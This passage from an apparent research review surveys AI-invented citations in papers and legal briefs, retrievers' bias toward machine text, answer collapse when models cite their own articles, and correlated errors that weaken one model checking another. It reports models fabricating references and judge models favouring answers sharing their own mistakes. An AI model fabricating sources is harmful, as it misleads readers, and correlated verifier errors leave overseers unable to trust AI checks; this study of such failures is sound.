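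The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect but fairly strong. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references. Review removed few of them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked the citations in 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences against several catalogues. They then examined by hand every paper with at least one citation that had no close match, and confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

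*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar audit of 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. Software flagged 2,530 citations, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. The checkers confirmed 739 as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and the rest were real papers cited with the wrong details. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. People produced untraceable references before chatbots did. For example, a paper at a security conference in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, cited a nonexistent 2021 paper called "Heimdallr".

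Smaller fields show the same jump. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 computing-education papers. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### When the detector is wrong

Most of the citations that software flagged in these audits were real. People who checked by hand confirmed that only 29% of the flagged citations in Xu and colleagues' audit were fabricated, and they found an invented reference in only 10% of the papers that Sakai and colleagues examined. An audit without a manual check can therefore greatly overcount fabricated citations.

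In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) describes a correction to his own work. In January 2026 he reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced, and he attributed this to hallucination. He rechecked the citations after a reader's question, and in November he published a correction that put the fabrication rate at 0.14%.

His original program read references from PDF text. Where the extraction lost a space, a paper's permanent identifier ran into the next word, so the lookup failed and the program recorded a hallucination. It also mistook fragments of tables for citations. Of the 939 items it had recorded as hallucinations, 652 led to the cited work once he used the authors' source files, and none was a fabrication. The new check found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. Nine were in papers from which the first program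 had extracted no citations.

İlter prepared the final verdicts with help from Anthropic's Claude and reviewed them himself, but no one else checked them independently. Even if the four references he could not resolve were all fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19%.

| Audit | Papers checked | Result | How confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million preprints and journal articles | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, by archive (August 2025) | Rise above the level before ChatGPT |
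| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 language-processing papers | 0.28% of papers in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 | By hand |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 AI and security papers | 0.89% of papers a year in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 (includes real papers with wrong details) | By hand |
| İlter | 50 surveys of language models | 0.14% of references, in 4 of the 50 papers | By hand, with Claude |

İlter's mistake probably doesn't cast much doubt on Zhao and colleagues' much larger count. An extraction error that stays constant over the years is already in their baseline and cancels out. Only an error that grew after 2022 would inflate the estimate, for example if authors began citing more material that the catalogues don't cover.

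Zhao and colleagues describe fabricated references scattered thinly across many papers, while 11 of İlter's 13 came from two papers. But the worse of those two had seven fabrications among 336 references, or about 2%, so Zhao and colleagues' method would also have counted it as a mostly sound paper with a few bad references, the kind that is hard for a reviewer to spot.

All these counts are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues compared only titles, so they would have missed citations that gave a real title with invented authors. Sakai and colleagues looked only at citations that appeared to point to their own field's conferences or to arXiv.

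### How an invented reference gains a second life

One conference paper from 2025 cites "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. Sakai and colleagues found no such paper at the conference named in the citation, or anywhere else. Google Scholar listed it anyway, and another paper had cited it too.

Google Scholar has entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. One author's invented reference can therefore become an entry, which another author then copies without using AI. For this reason, Sakai and colleagues argue against automatically punishing authors whose papers contain an invented reference.

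Ordinary mistakes already spread this way. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited a real paper on a method called AugMix under the same wrong title. They traced the error to a probable source, the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. In their survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% of authors said they copied ready-made citation entries without checking them.

A count of fabricated references can miss those that enough papers have copied. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, which keeps obscure but real works from being counted as fabricated. They found a growing number of references that matched no real publication but already had entries in Google Scholar.

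The same problem could weaken a promising filter, which is to check whether several models give the same citation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations that ten commercial models produced on request. Overall, 16.5% were accurate, but among those on which three or more models agreed, 95.6% were. Agreement is informative as long as the models invent references independently. If several models have learned the same fake reference from published papers, or retrieve it from the same catalogue, their agreement is not evidence that the reference is real. It is not yet clear how often that happens, and İlter considers it an open question whether fabricated references like the ones he found get copied into later work at all.

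### Three checks on a citation

To rely on a citation, a reader needs to know that the cited work exists, that it supports the statement it is cited for, and that it is sound. Tools advertised to "verify citations" often check only that the work exists.

In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) explains the limits of looking up citations. She writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit whose free lookup service compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. The service shows whether a case exists and where to read it. Someone still has to read the case carefully to tell whether it supports the point, and to check whether it is still good law with a citator, a service that tracks which decisions later courts have overturned.

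It can be hard to establish even whether a cited work exists. Nine of the 13 fabricated citations İlter examined were what he calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with its correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and an altered title. A tool that only looked up the identifier would have accepted the citation. Automatically comparing author names caught only two of the nine. İlter also wants tools to distinguish "not found" from "not checked", because a lookup that timed out gives no evidence about whether the source exists.

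A brief can mislead even when the cases it cites exist. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery in which the defendants complained of invented quotations and legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using a generative AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases had been cited to support. The court called that a coverup, according to Vaquill.

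Software can check whether a source supports a claim, but not yet reliably. Hobbs and Hinson, who work for the company that makes GauntletScore, tested it on 29,320 claims, each paired with a source document. The system questions three models from different providers and combines their answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 79.5%, level with the best published system. Guessing would score 50%. Two of the three models, used alone, caught only about 67% of the unsupported claims.

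Some audits merge the checks into one number. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that Haus Research examined 1,826 citations behind Perplexity's answers about technology companies. In 34.7% of them, the page either would not open or contained none of the figures cited. A page without the figures does not support the answer, but one that won't open may be invented, or it may be a real page that has moved or blocks automated visitors. Missing figures and pages that won't open need different remedies, and the combined percentage does not show which was more common.

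Social Science Space analyzed court incidents up to December 2025 and also found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type of error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. But fabricated citations are the easiest to catch, so they may rank first partly because of what people look for. Zhao and colleagues believe that in science, citing a real work for a claim it does not contain is more common than citing a fabricated one.

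Soundness gets the least attention. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Those decisions exist and may say exactly what the brief claims. A machine-written web page can pass the same two checks, because it exists and contains the statement that a chatbot attributes to it, even if that statement is false.

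### Machine-written pages

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found several such pages about itself in 2026. In a post on Techdirt, EFF's Josh Richman listed five nonexistent EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. He considers the site one of many that use AI to produce news cheaply.

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written depend on AI-content classifiers. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) cite their earlier work with colleagues, which found that new AI-generated articles are now as numerous as new articles written by people. Their 2026 study found that a substantial share of the pages AI systems cite is AI-generated. It used a similar method with GPTZero, a commercial classifier, and counted a page as AI-generated if GPTZero labelled it "AI" or "Mixed".

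Classifier errors matter less here than for invented references. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of human articles and misses 10% of machine-written ones. If half of all articles are machine-written, it will flag 47.5% of the total, which is close to the true share. If only 1% are machine-written, it will flag almost 6%. A finding of about half is therefore fairly robust to errors of that size, but these error rates are hypothetical, and GPTZero's real rates on web articles could be worse.

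The definition is a bigger problem, because if the "Mixed" label counts as AI, an article that a person wrote and partly rewrote with a chatbot can fall in the same category as one that nobody read before publication. Counting new articles also gives a page with no readers the same weight as a front-page story. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which sells services to help companies appear in search results and AI answers. Graphite benefits when marketers worry about AI content, so an independent estimate would be useful.

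Some publishers write pages for AI systems to find. The AI Downside describes an audit by Trellner Research of three linked web domains that had generated 215,128 "best software" pages. Together, the domains had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. One model's output thus reached another company's answers on a large scale, although the report does not identify what generated the pages.

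It is harder to say how much of that success was due to manipulation. The pages' makers may have learned how to rank highly in Perplexity's search system, or there may have been little else to find, since few independent writers compare obscure business software. State propaganda attracts fact-checkers, which may be one reason chatbots did well in the NPR and NewsGuard test of foreign falsehoods, but hardly anyone publishes rebuttals to software rankings.

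## Experiments on search systems that retrieve synthetic text

When a chatbot cites a machine-written page, the page may have ranked highly because of how models write, because it suited the query, or because nobody had published anything better. Experimenters can separate these causes by giving a search system human and machine-written versions of the same passage, or by adding known numbers of synthetic pages to a fixed collection.

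The search systems in these experiments rank pages in different ways. Keyword ranking, usually with a formula called BM25, scores a page by how often the query's words appear in it and gives more weight to rare words. A neural retriever converts the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the passage by how closely the two lists match. It can find a passage that shares no words with the query, but the numbers don't show why one passage ranked above another. Some systems also use a language model to reorder the results.

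### Source bias

Sunhao Dai and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite human-written passages while keeping the meaning, then searched a collection containing both versions. Neural retrievers tended to rank the rewritten passages higher, an effect the team named source bias in 2024. Researchers also call this a preference for machine text, meaning only that the retrievers give such text higher scores.

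Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test with four retrievers and got the same result. In a collection of scientific abstracts, a retriever called ANCE ranked the AI-generated version of a correct passage first for 24.7% of queries and the human version first for 15.3%. Other researchers have reported the same preference for AI-generated pictures and videos. Keyword ranking shows no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

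Early explanations attributed the bias to architecture. Most neural retrievers are built on language models, so they might favour text from similar systems. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposed a more specific cause, that retrievers might be treating predictability as a sign of relevance. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and machine-written text usually has lower perplexity. Others have described the bias as a distribution mismatch, a general term for when a system is trained on one kind of data and then used on another.

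Xion and Nejdl found problems with the first two explanations. Before training on labelled searches, Meta's retriever Contriever ranked human abstracts first for 27.7% of queries and versions by Llama 2, also a Meta model, first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, Microsoft's large collection of search queries with relevant passages marked, it ranked the human version first for 24.0% and the machine version first for 31.0%, though its architecture had not changed. The researchers also measured perplexity with each retriever's own encoder. The more predictable passage in a pair scored higher only about half the time, but it should usually have done so if predictability drove the ranking.

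### What relevance training teaches

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested the training explanation on a larger scale in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, using 13 retrievers and 14 sets of searches over paired human and Llama 2 passages. They calculated the share of the top five places that went to human text, weighting higher places more heavily, and subtracted the share that went to machine text. The result ranges from 1 (all human) to −1 (all machine). For example, it is −0.28 if machine-written passages take first, third and fifth place.

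Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a query. All five were biased towards machine text on all 14 sets, by between 0.01 and 0.34, and the bias was statistically significant in 61 of the 70 combinations of retriever and set. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight retrievers on MS MARCO. By a count of their published scores, the three favoured machine text in 16 of 42 combinations before the training and in 38 afterwards. Eight combinations shifted away from machine text, but all of these had favoured it before the training. The training seems to have pulled the retrievers towards a moderate preference for machine text, whatever their initial preference.

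Relevance labels can have this effect because of how a retriever learns. In each training example it gets a query, a passage marked relevant (the positive) and some other passages (the negatives), and it learns to score the positive higher. In theory, the best possible score for passage d and query q is

s(q, d) = log [ p_pos(d | q) / p_neg(d) ] + C(q)

Here p_pos is the probability that d is the positive for that query, p_neg is the probability of drawing d as a negative, and C(q) is the same for every passage. Any trait that is more common among positives therefore raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with the query. In MS MARCO, the positives are more predictable than the remaining passages and use slightly rarer words. Llama 2's rewrites differ from the human originals in the same two ways, which raises their scores too.

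Two interventions support this account. The average preference for machine text was 0.023 when all the negatives were passages that people had marked relevant to other queries, which gave both sides of the comparison a similar style. It was 0.109 when the negatives were chosen from the wider collection because they looked deceptively relevant. The researchers also removed from each embedding the component that separates machine text from human text. On five of the sets, this cut the preference by a third to nine-tenths, depending on the retriever, and it usually reduced the preference for text from Alibaba's Qwen3 as well.

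Predictability's strongest correlation with a retriever's scores was −0.033, which explains about 0.1% of the variation, so other traits of machine text must matter more. Changing the negatives also changed how hard the training was, and the retrievers with the weakest preference were worse at finding relevant passages. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor to source bias and do not claim it is the only cause.

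Relevance training can also teach a retriever to prefer human text. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human passages from Natural Questions, a collection built from Google searches, it ranked the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the machine version first for 14.6%. Training on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages reversed the preference, with the human version first for 22.1% and the machine version first for 36.7%. They trained and tested on the same collection, so Contriever may partly have learned to favour familiar text. Still, a developer who trains a retriever on today's web without checking who wrote the pages could accidentally strengthen its preference for machine text.

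### A pool that fills with synthetic pages

Most of Huang and colleagues' retrievers had a modest bias toward machine text. An average bias of 0.1 gives machine text about 55% of the weighted places when both human and machine versions are available. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, by researchers at the South Korean search company NAVER, examines what happens when synthetic pages outnumber real ones.

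GPT-5-nano wrote the 20 synthetic pages for each query by combining random selections of the ten real ones. The experimenters told it to act as a search-engine optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the originals. Each time they added a page, either BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the pool. GPT-5-nano then wrote an answer from the top ten pages, citing its sources, and the larger GPT-5-mini marked the answer. All the models came from OpenAI.

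| Synthetic share of pool | BM25: top ten | BM25: citations | BM25: answers correct | GPT-5-nano: top ten | GPT-5-nano: citations | GPT-5-nano: answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

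Synthetic pages made up more than their share of the top ten results, but this is weak evidence of source bias. When the full set of synthetic pages was included, BM25, which contains no language model, ranked about as many of them in the top ten as GPT-5-nano did. The synthetic pages probably ranked high because they contained the right keywords, which their writer had copied from pages that already ranked well.

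Accuracy held because the synthetic pages were more often correct: GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of them factually correct against the reference answers, compared with 51.7% of the originals. A page compiled from several others is more likely to contain the right answer. The answering model may also have learned many of the answers in training, since MS MARCO is an old and widely used collection, but the experimenters did not report the model's accuracy without any pages. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which four small models answered between 40% and 52% of questions correctly with no documents.

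A user who checked only the answers would not have noticed that the evidence behind them had become much narrower. All 20 synthetic pages for a query come from the same ten originals, so an error in one original could spread to several pages. The experiment did not measure how much the pages overlapped in content, so it shows a loss of independent sources more clearly than a loss of varied information.

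### Deliberately false pages

The same researchers ran a second version with misleading pages. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the originals, then replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones. These pages made up 24% of BM25's top ten results when they were half of the pool, and 19% when they were two-thirds of it. When GPT-5-nano did the ranking, they made up less than 0.1%.

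The paper presents this as resilience in the model-based ranker, but BM25's result suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of it. BM25 cannot judge truth, yet it gave only 19% of the places to the false pages, which made up 67% of the pool. Those pages must have matched the queries poorly, and a model-based ranker would detect that even if it could not detect false claims. The pages were also not reliably false, since GPT-5-mini judged 38% of them correct. Someone trying to deceive would start from pages that already rank well and change one fact, which the experiment did not test.

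The answering model acted as a second filter, giving no more than 0.5% of its citations to the false pages even with BM25 ranking. Accuracy still fell slightly, from 68.2% to 65.6%, perhaps because the false pages had displaced useful ones.

### When a model reads its own articles

In the NAVER experiment, every synthetic page was based on real pages. Druck and Smith instead allowed synthetic pages to draw on earlier synthetic pages. They collected the pages that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions and had a model answer each question ten times from those pages. The model then expanded an answer into an online article, which joined or replaced the original pages before the next round of answers.

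Druck and Smith tried three versions of the experiment, in which they replaced every page in each round, replaced one page per round, or added articles to a pool that the model had to search. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and some used Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For questions that compare products, people or places, they counted the answers as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same ones. For more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, they counted the answers as collapsed when the two answers in every pair they sampled were paraphrases of each other.

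Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. Some questions had collapsed answers from the start, including almost a third of the general questions in one group. But in the largest group, which had 742 comparison questions with a search step, the share with collapsed answers rose from 7% to 74%. No collapse occurred in a control without the model's own articles.

Which answers survived was partly luck. When asked for the best current Twitch streamers, GPT-5.2 at first mentioned xQc in half of its answers and Ninja in many. By the fifth round of one run, xQc was in every answer and Ninja was in none. Nine runs of the same question ended with different sets of names. Across the experiments, even names that had appeared in all ten initial answers dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. A user who repeated the question to check the answer would get the same list every time and could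 easily mistake this consistency for reliability.

A single article was often enough to start the process. For the comparison questions, Druck and Smith examined what GPT-5.2 cited just after the first article had entered the set. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. GPT-5.2 also rated its own articles as better in some respects and more direct in answering the question. But among pages with top ratings for directness, organisation and relevance, it cited its own 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%. A regression that controlled for eight quality ratings estimated the advantage of a model's own article at 26 percentage points. AI authorship as such had no significant effect.

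This does not show that GPT-5.2 recognises its own prose. Each article expanded an answer the model had just given to the same question, so it agreed with what the model was already inclined to say. It also summarised the pages around it, which made it a convenient source for almost any point. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of style. To do so, they would need articles by another model, or by the same model but giving a different answer.

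### Machine text in general, or the model's own?

Research on source bias finds an advantage for machine-written text whichever model wrote it, whereas Druck and Smith find almost none except for the model's own articles. The findings differ partly because source bias research measures how a retriever ranks pages, while Druck and Smith measure how often a language model cites the pages it receives.

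The NAVER experiment measured both retrieval and citation, which can favour the same pages or different ones. When a third of the pool was synthetic, the optimised pages made up 43% of BM25's top ten and 56% of the citations. The false pages made up as much as 24% of the top ten but almost none of the citations. Druck and Smith began with pages that ChatGPT or Google had already retrieved and cited, so any ranking advantage for machine text would have taken effect before their experiment started.

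But the two steps can't be the whole explanation. In Druck and Smith's version with a search step, the system also retrieved the model's own articles more often than expected by chance. Models can also favour machine-written text in general, even without a retriever. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gave models a human-written and a machine-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film, and they mostly chose the machine-written one.

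The final version of that experiment also had five models, including ones from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, judge descriptions written by all five. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges did so 36% of the time. Models favoured their own text by an extra 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The design would probably have detected an advantage of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one may exist.

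A verifier has to find facts, which is a different task from choosing an attractive product description. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions using pairs of passages, drawn from text written by people and by both models. When both passages were correct, authorship made little difference, and the order of the passages mattered more. When a true passage by a person was paired with a false one by the model itself, the models followed the true one in 67% to 81% of cases.

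GPT-3.5 was much more likely to choose its own passages when it had written them to answer the question than when it had paraphrased a human text. In samples of 100 passages, it chose the ones written as answers 86% of the time in one collection and 75% in another. Llama 2 did not consistently prefer its own. The GPT-3.5 result resembles Druck and Smith's, since their articles were also written to answer the question.

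Ross and colleagues held the facts constant in a different way, by having Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrite Wikipedia pages. They then tested four smaller models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba on 2,391 questions. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the rewritten page still contained the answer. Google's smaller model answered 79.4% of questions correctly from Gemma's paraphrases and 80.7% from Llama's, so it did no better with text from its own model family. But each model saw only one version at a time, so the test doesn't show which version a model would cite if it had both.

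| Study | Who wrote the text | Who ranked or read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2 (Meta), some Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 13 neural retrievers from various developers | Those trained on relevance labels ranked machine text higher |
| *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* | GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | BM25 and GPT-5-nano | Optimised pages over-represented with either ranker |
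| Druck and Smith | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model that wrote it | Large advantage for the model's own articles |
| Żatuchin | Five models, several developers | The same five, in every pairing | Large shared preference for machine text, no clear extra for a model's own |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 2, people | GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | Authorship mattered little unless GPT-3.5 had written to fit the question |
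| Ross and colleagues | Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 | Models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba | Accuracy followed the facts, not the model family |

One earlier result suggests that models favour their own text. In a 2024 experiment by Hexiang Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin also reanalysed, models leaned about 15 points further towards passages they had generated themselves. They leaned about as strongly towards passages by another model from the same developer. Those passages agreed with the model's existing answer to the question, so this result, like Druck and Smith's, doesn't separate the effect of authorship from that of agreement.

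The most plausible interpretation is that a page gains most when it answers the question directly and matches what the model reading it would say anyway. An article written by that same model does both. An article by another developer's model might do nearly as well if the two models tend to give the same answers, and then having separate developers would offer little protection against collapse. Druck and Smith leave testing this to future work, but they cite a 2025 simulation by Tianyu Wang and colleagues in which different models shared one database and their answers became more alike over time.

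### How much of the cited evidence is synthetic

The simulations matter more if real search systems already cite many machine-written pages. Druck and Smith ran GPTZero on the pages ChatGPT cited when answering their questions. It classified 42.7% as AI-generated in June 2026, up from about 39% in January. This count, too, includes pages labelled "Mixed" and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result.

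*Synthetic Sources*, an audit by researchers at Northwestern University, found a much lower figure. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran a different classifier, Pangram, on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract. About 16% of these pages appeared to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

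The two estimates for ChatGPT differ almost sixfold, and the choice of classifier probably explains little of the gap. When the Northwestern researchers ran both classifiers on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, Pangram flagged 72 and GPTZero 73. Each missed about three in ten, so both estimates may be too low. The Northwestern figure is also a share of everything ChatGPT cited, including pages the researchers couldn't read, which lowers it.

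The choice of questions probably matters most. Druck and Smith's sample consists largely of requests for the best product or service, and companies mass-produce pages for such questions. For their more general questions, the share was 27.5%. Neither figure describes the web as a whole, and a verifier's exposure to synthetic text will depend heavily on what people ask it.

Blocking the worst sites would not remove most of the AI-generated pages. In the Northwestern audit, the 35 sites with the most citations to AI-generated pages accounted for only a quarter of the total, and two-thirds of the sites with any such page had just one. The eighth-largest source, with 28 pages, was factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so a chatbot that cites it is using another AI system's research as evidence.

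## Experiments on whether a second developer's model is an independent check

A user who doubts one chatbot's verdict can ask another company's chatbot. Some automated systems similarly have one model check another's work, or have several models vote. The second opinion adds less if both models tend to be wrong about the same things.

Suppose two verifiers each miss 20% of fakes. If their mistakes are independent, the second also misses 20% of the fakes that got past the first, so 4% get past both. But if the second misses 60% of the fakes that got past the first, 12% get past both. Adding the second verifier still cuts the misses from 20% to 12%, but three times as many fakes get through as would if the mistakes were independent.

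Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the verifiers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the fakes, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the verifiers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both verifiers miss exactly the same fakes. In the example, the first term is 4% and the second is 16% times ρ, so a joint miss rate of 12% means a correlation of 0.5. Lowering the correlation doesn't help much if the new verifier is also less accurate. Replacing the second verifier with one that has a correlation of 0.3 with the first but misses 30% of fakes would lower the joint miss rate only from 12% to 11.5%.

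For larger groups, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between pairs. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more sources never raises the total above 1/r, which in this case is 2.

### How often models make the same mistakes

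In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions to count how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Pairs of the 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of the 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

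Sharing a developer raised agreement between two models by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. On HELM, agreement also rose by about five points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

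This measure doesn't work for a question like "is this picture real?", because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that works for both kinds of question:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. It uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, if available. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The two correlated verifiers in the example agree on 84% of fakes, since both catch the same 72% and both miss the same 12%. Independent verifiers would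 agree on 68%, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

Newer models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent voters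 with the same accuracy.

People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Using one model per developer didn't help. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

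Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would make every model appear wrong.

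Three of these studies compared models from the same developer with models from different ones. The table gives the correlation between their errors.

| Study | Task | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relation between two sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, simpler classifier | True and false statements | 0.36 | 0.26 |
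| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic classifier | True and false statements | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In every comparison, errors were slightly less correlated between models from different developers than between models from the same developer. For two verifiers that each miss 20% of fakes, differences in correlation of this size would lower the share of fakes that both miss by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

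Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept the same false statement. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of 15 open models, whether each model treated a statement as true. With one kind of classifier, the two models in a pair both accepted 9.8% of false statements if they shared a developer and 8.9% if they didn't. With the other kind, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company choosing a second verifier would learn far more by testing the pair than by checking who made the models.

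The same researchers describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the truth. They give both models a statement and its opposite in separate questions. If both models accept both statements, both have made a mistake. On three sets of statements, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the false statements that both models accepted in their ordinary answers. It can't catch an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. NewsGuard's analysts asked chatbots a similar pair of questions, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", though both answers could be "yes" for a partly edited video.

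None of these experiments used pictures, but models from different developers can fail together on pictures too. In the receipt study, all four models, from three developers, accepted the picture of burnt toast with diced tomatoes.

### When the judge reads another model's work

In most of these experiments, every model answered the same fixed questions. A verifier that reads another model's text may also treat it differently depending on which model wrote it. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that models favour their own output when judging text, an effect called self-preference. Researchers often try to avoid this by using a different model as the judge.

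Goel and colleagues tested whether a model from a second developer is an independent check. Nine models from Alibaba, Meta, Google and Mistral marked written answers by 39 models, from their own developers and others, without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Meta's model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, including models from other developers.

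Without an answer key, a judge model compares each answer with the one it would have given, so it accepts any mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues showed this effect with multiple-choice answers, which have no prose style, so it doesn't depend on the judge preferring how a text is written. They used the answers of each developer's best model as the key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

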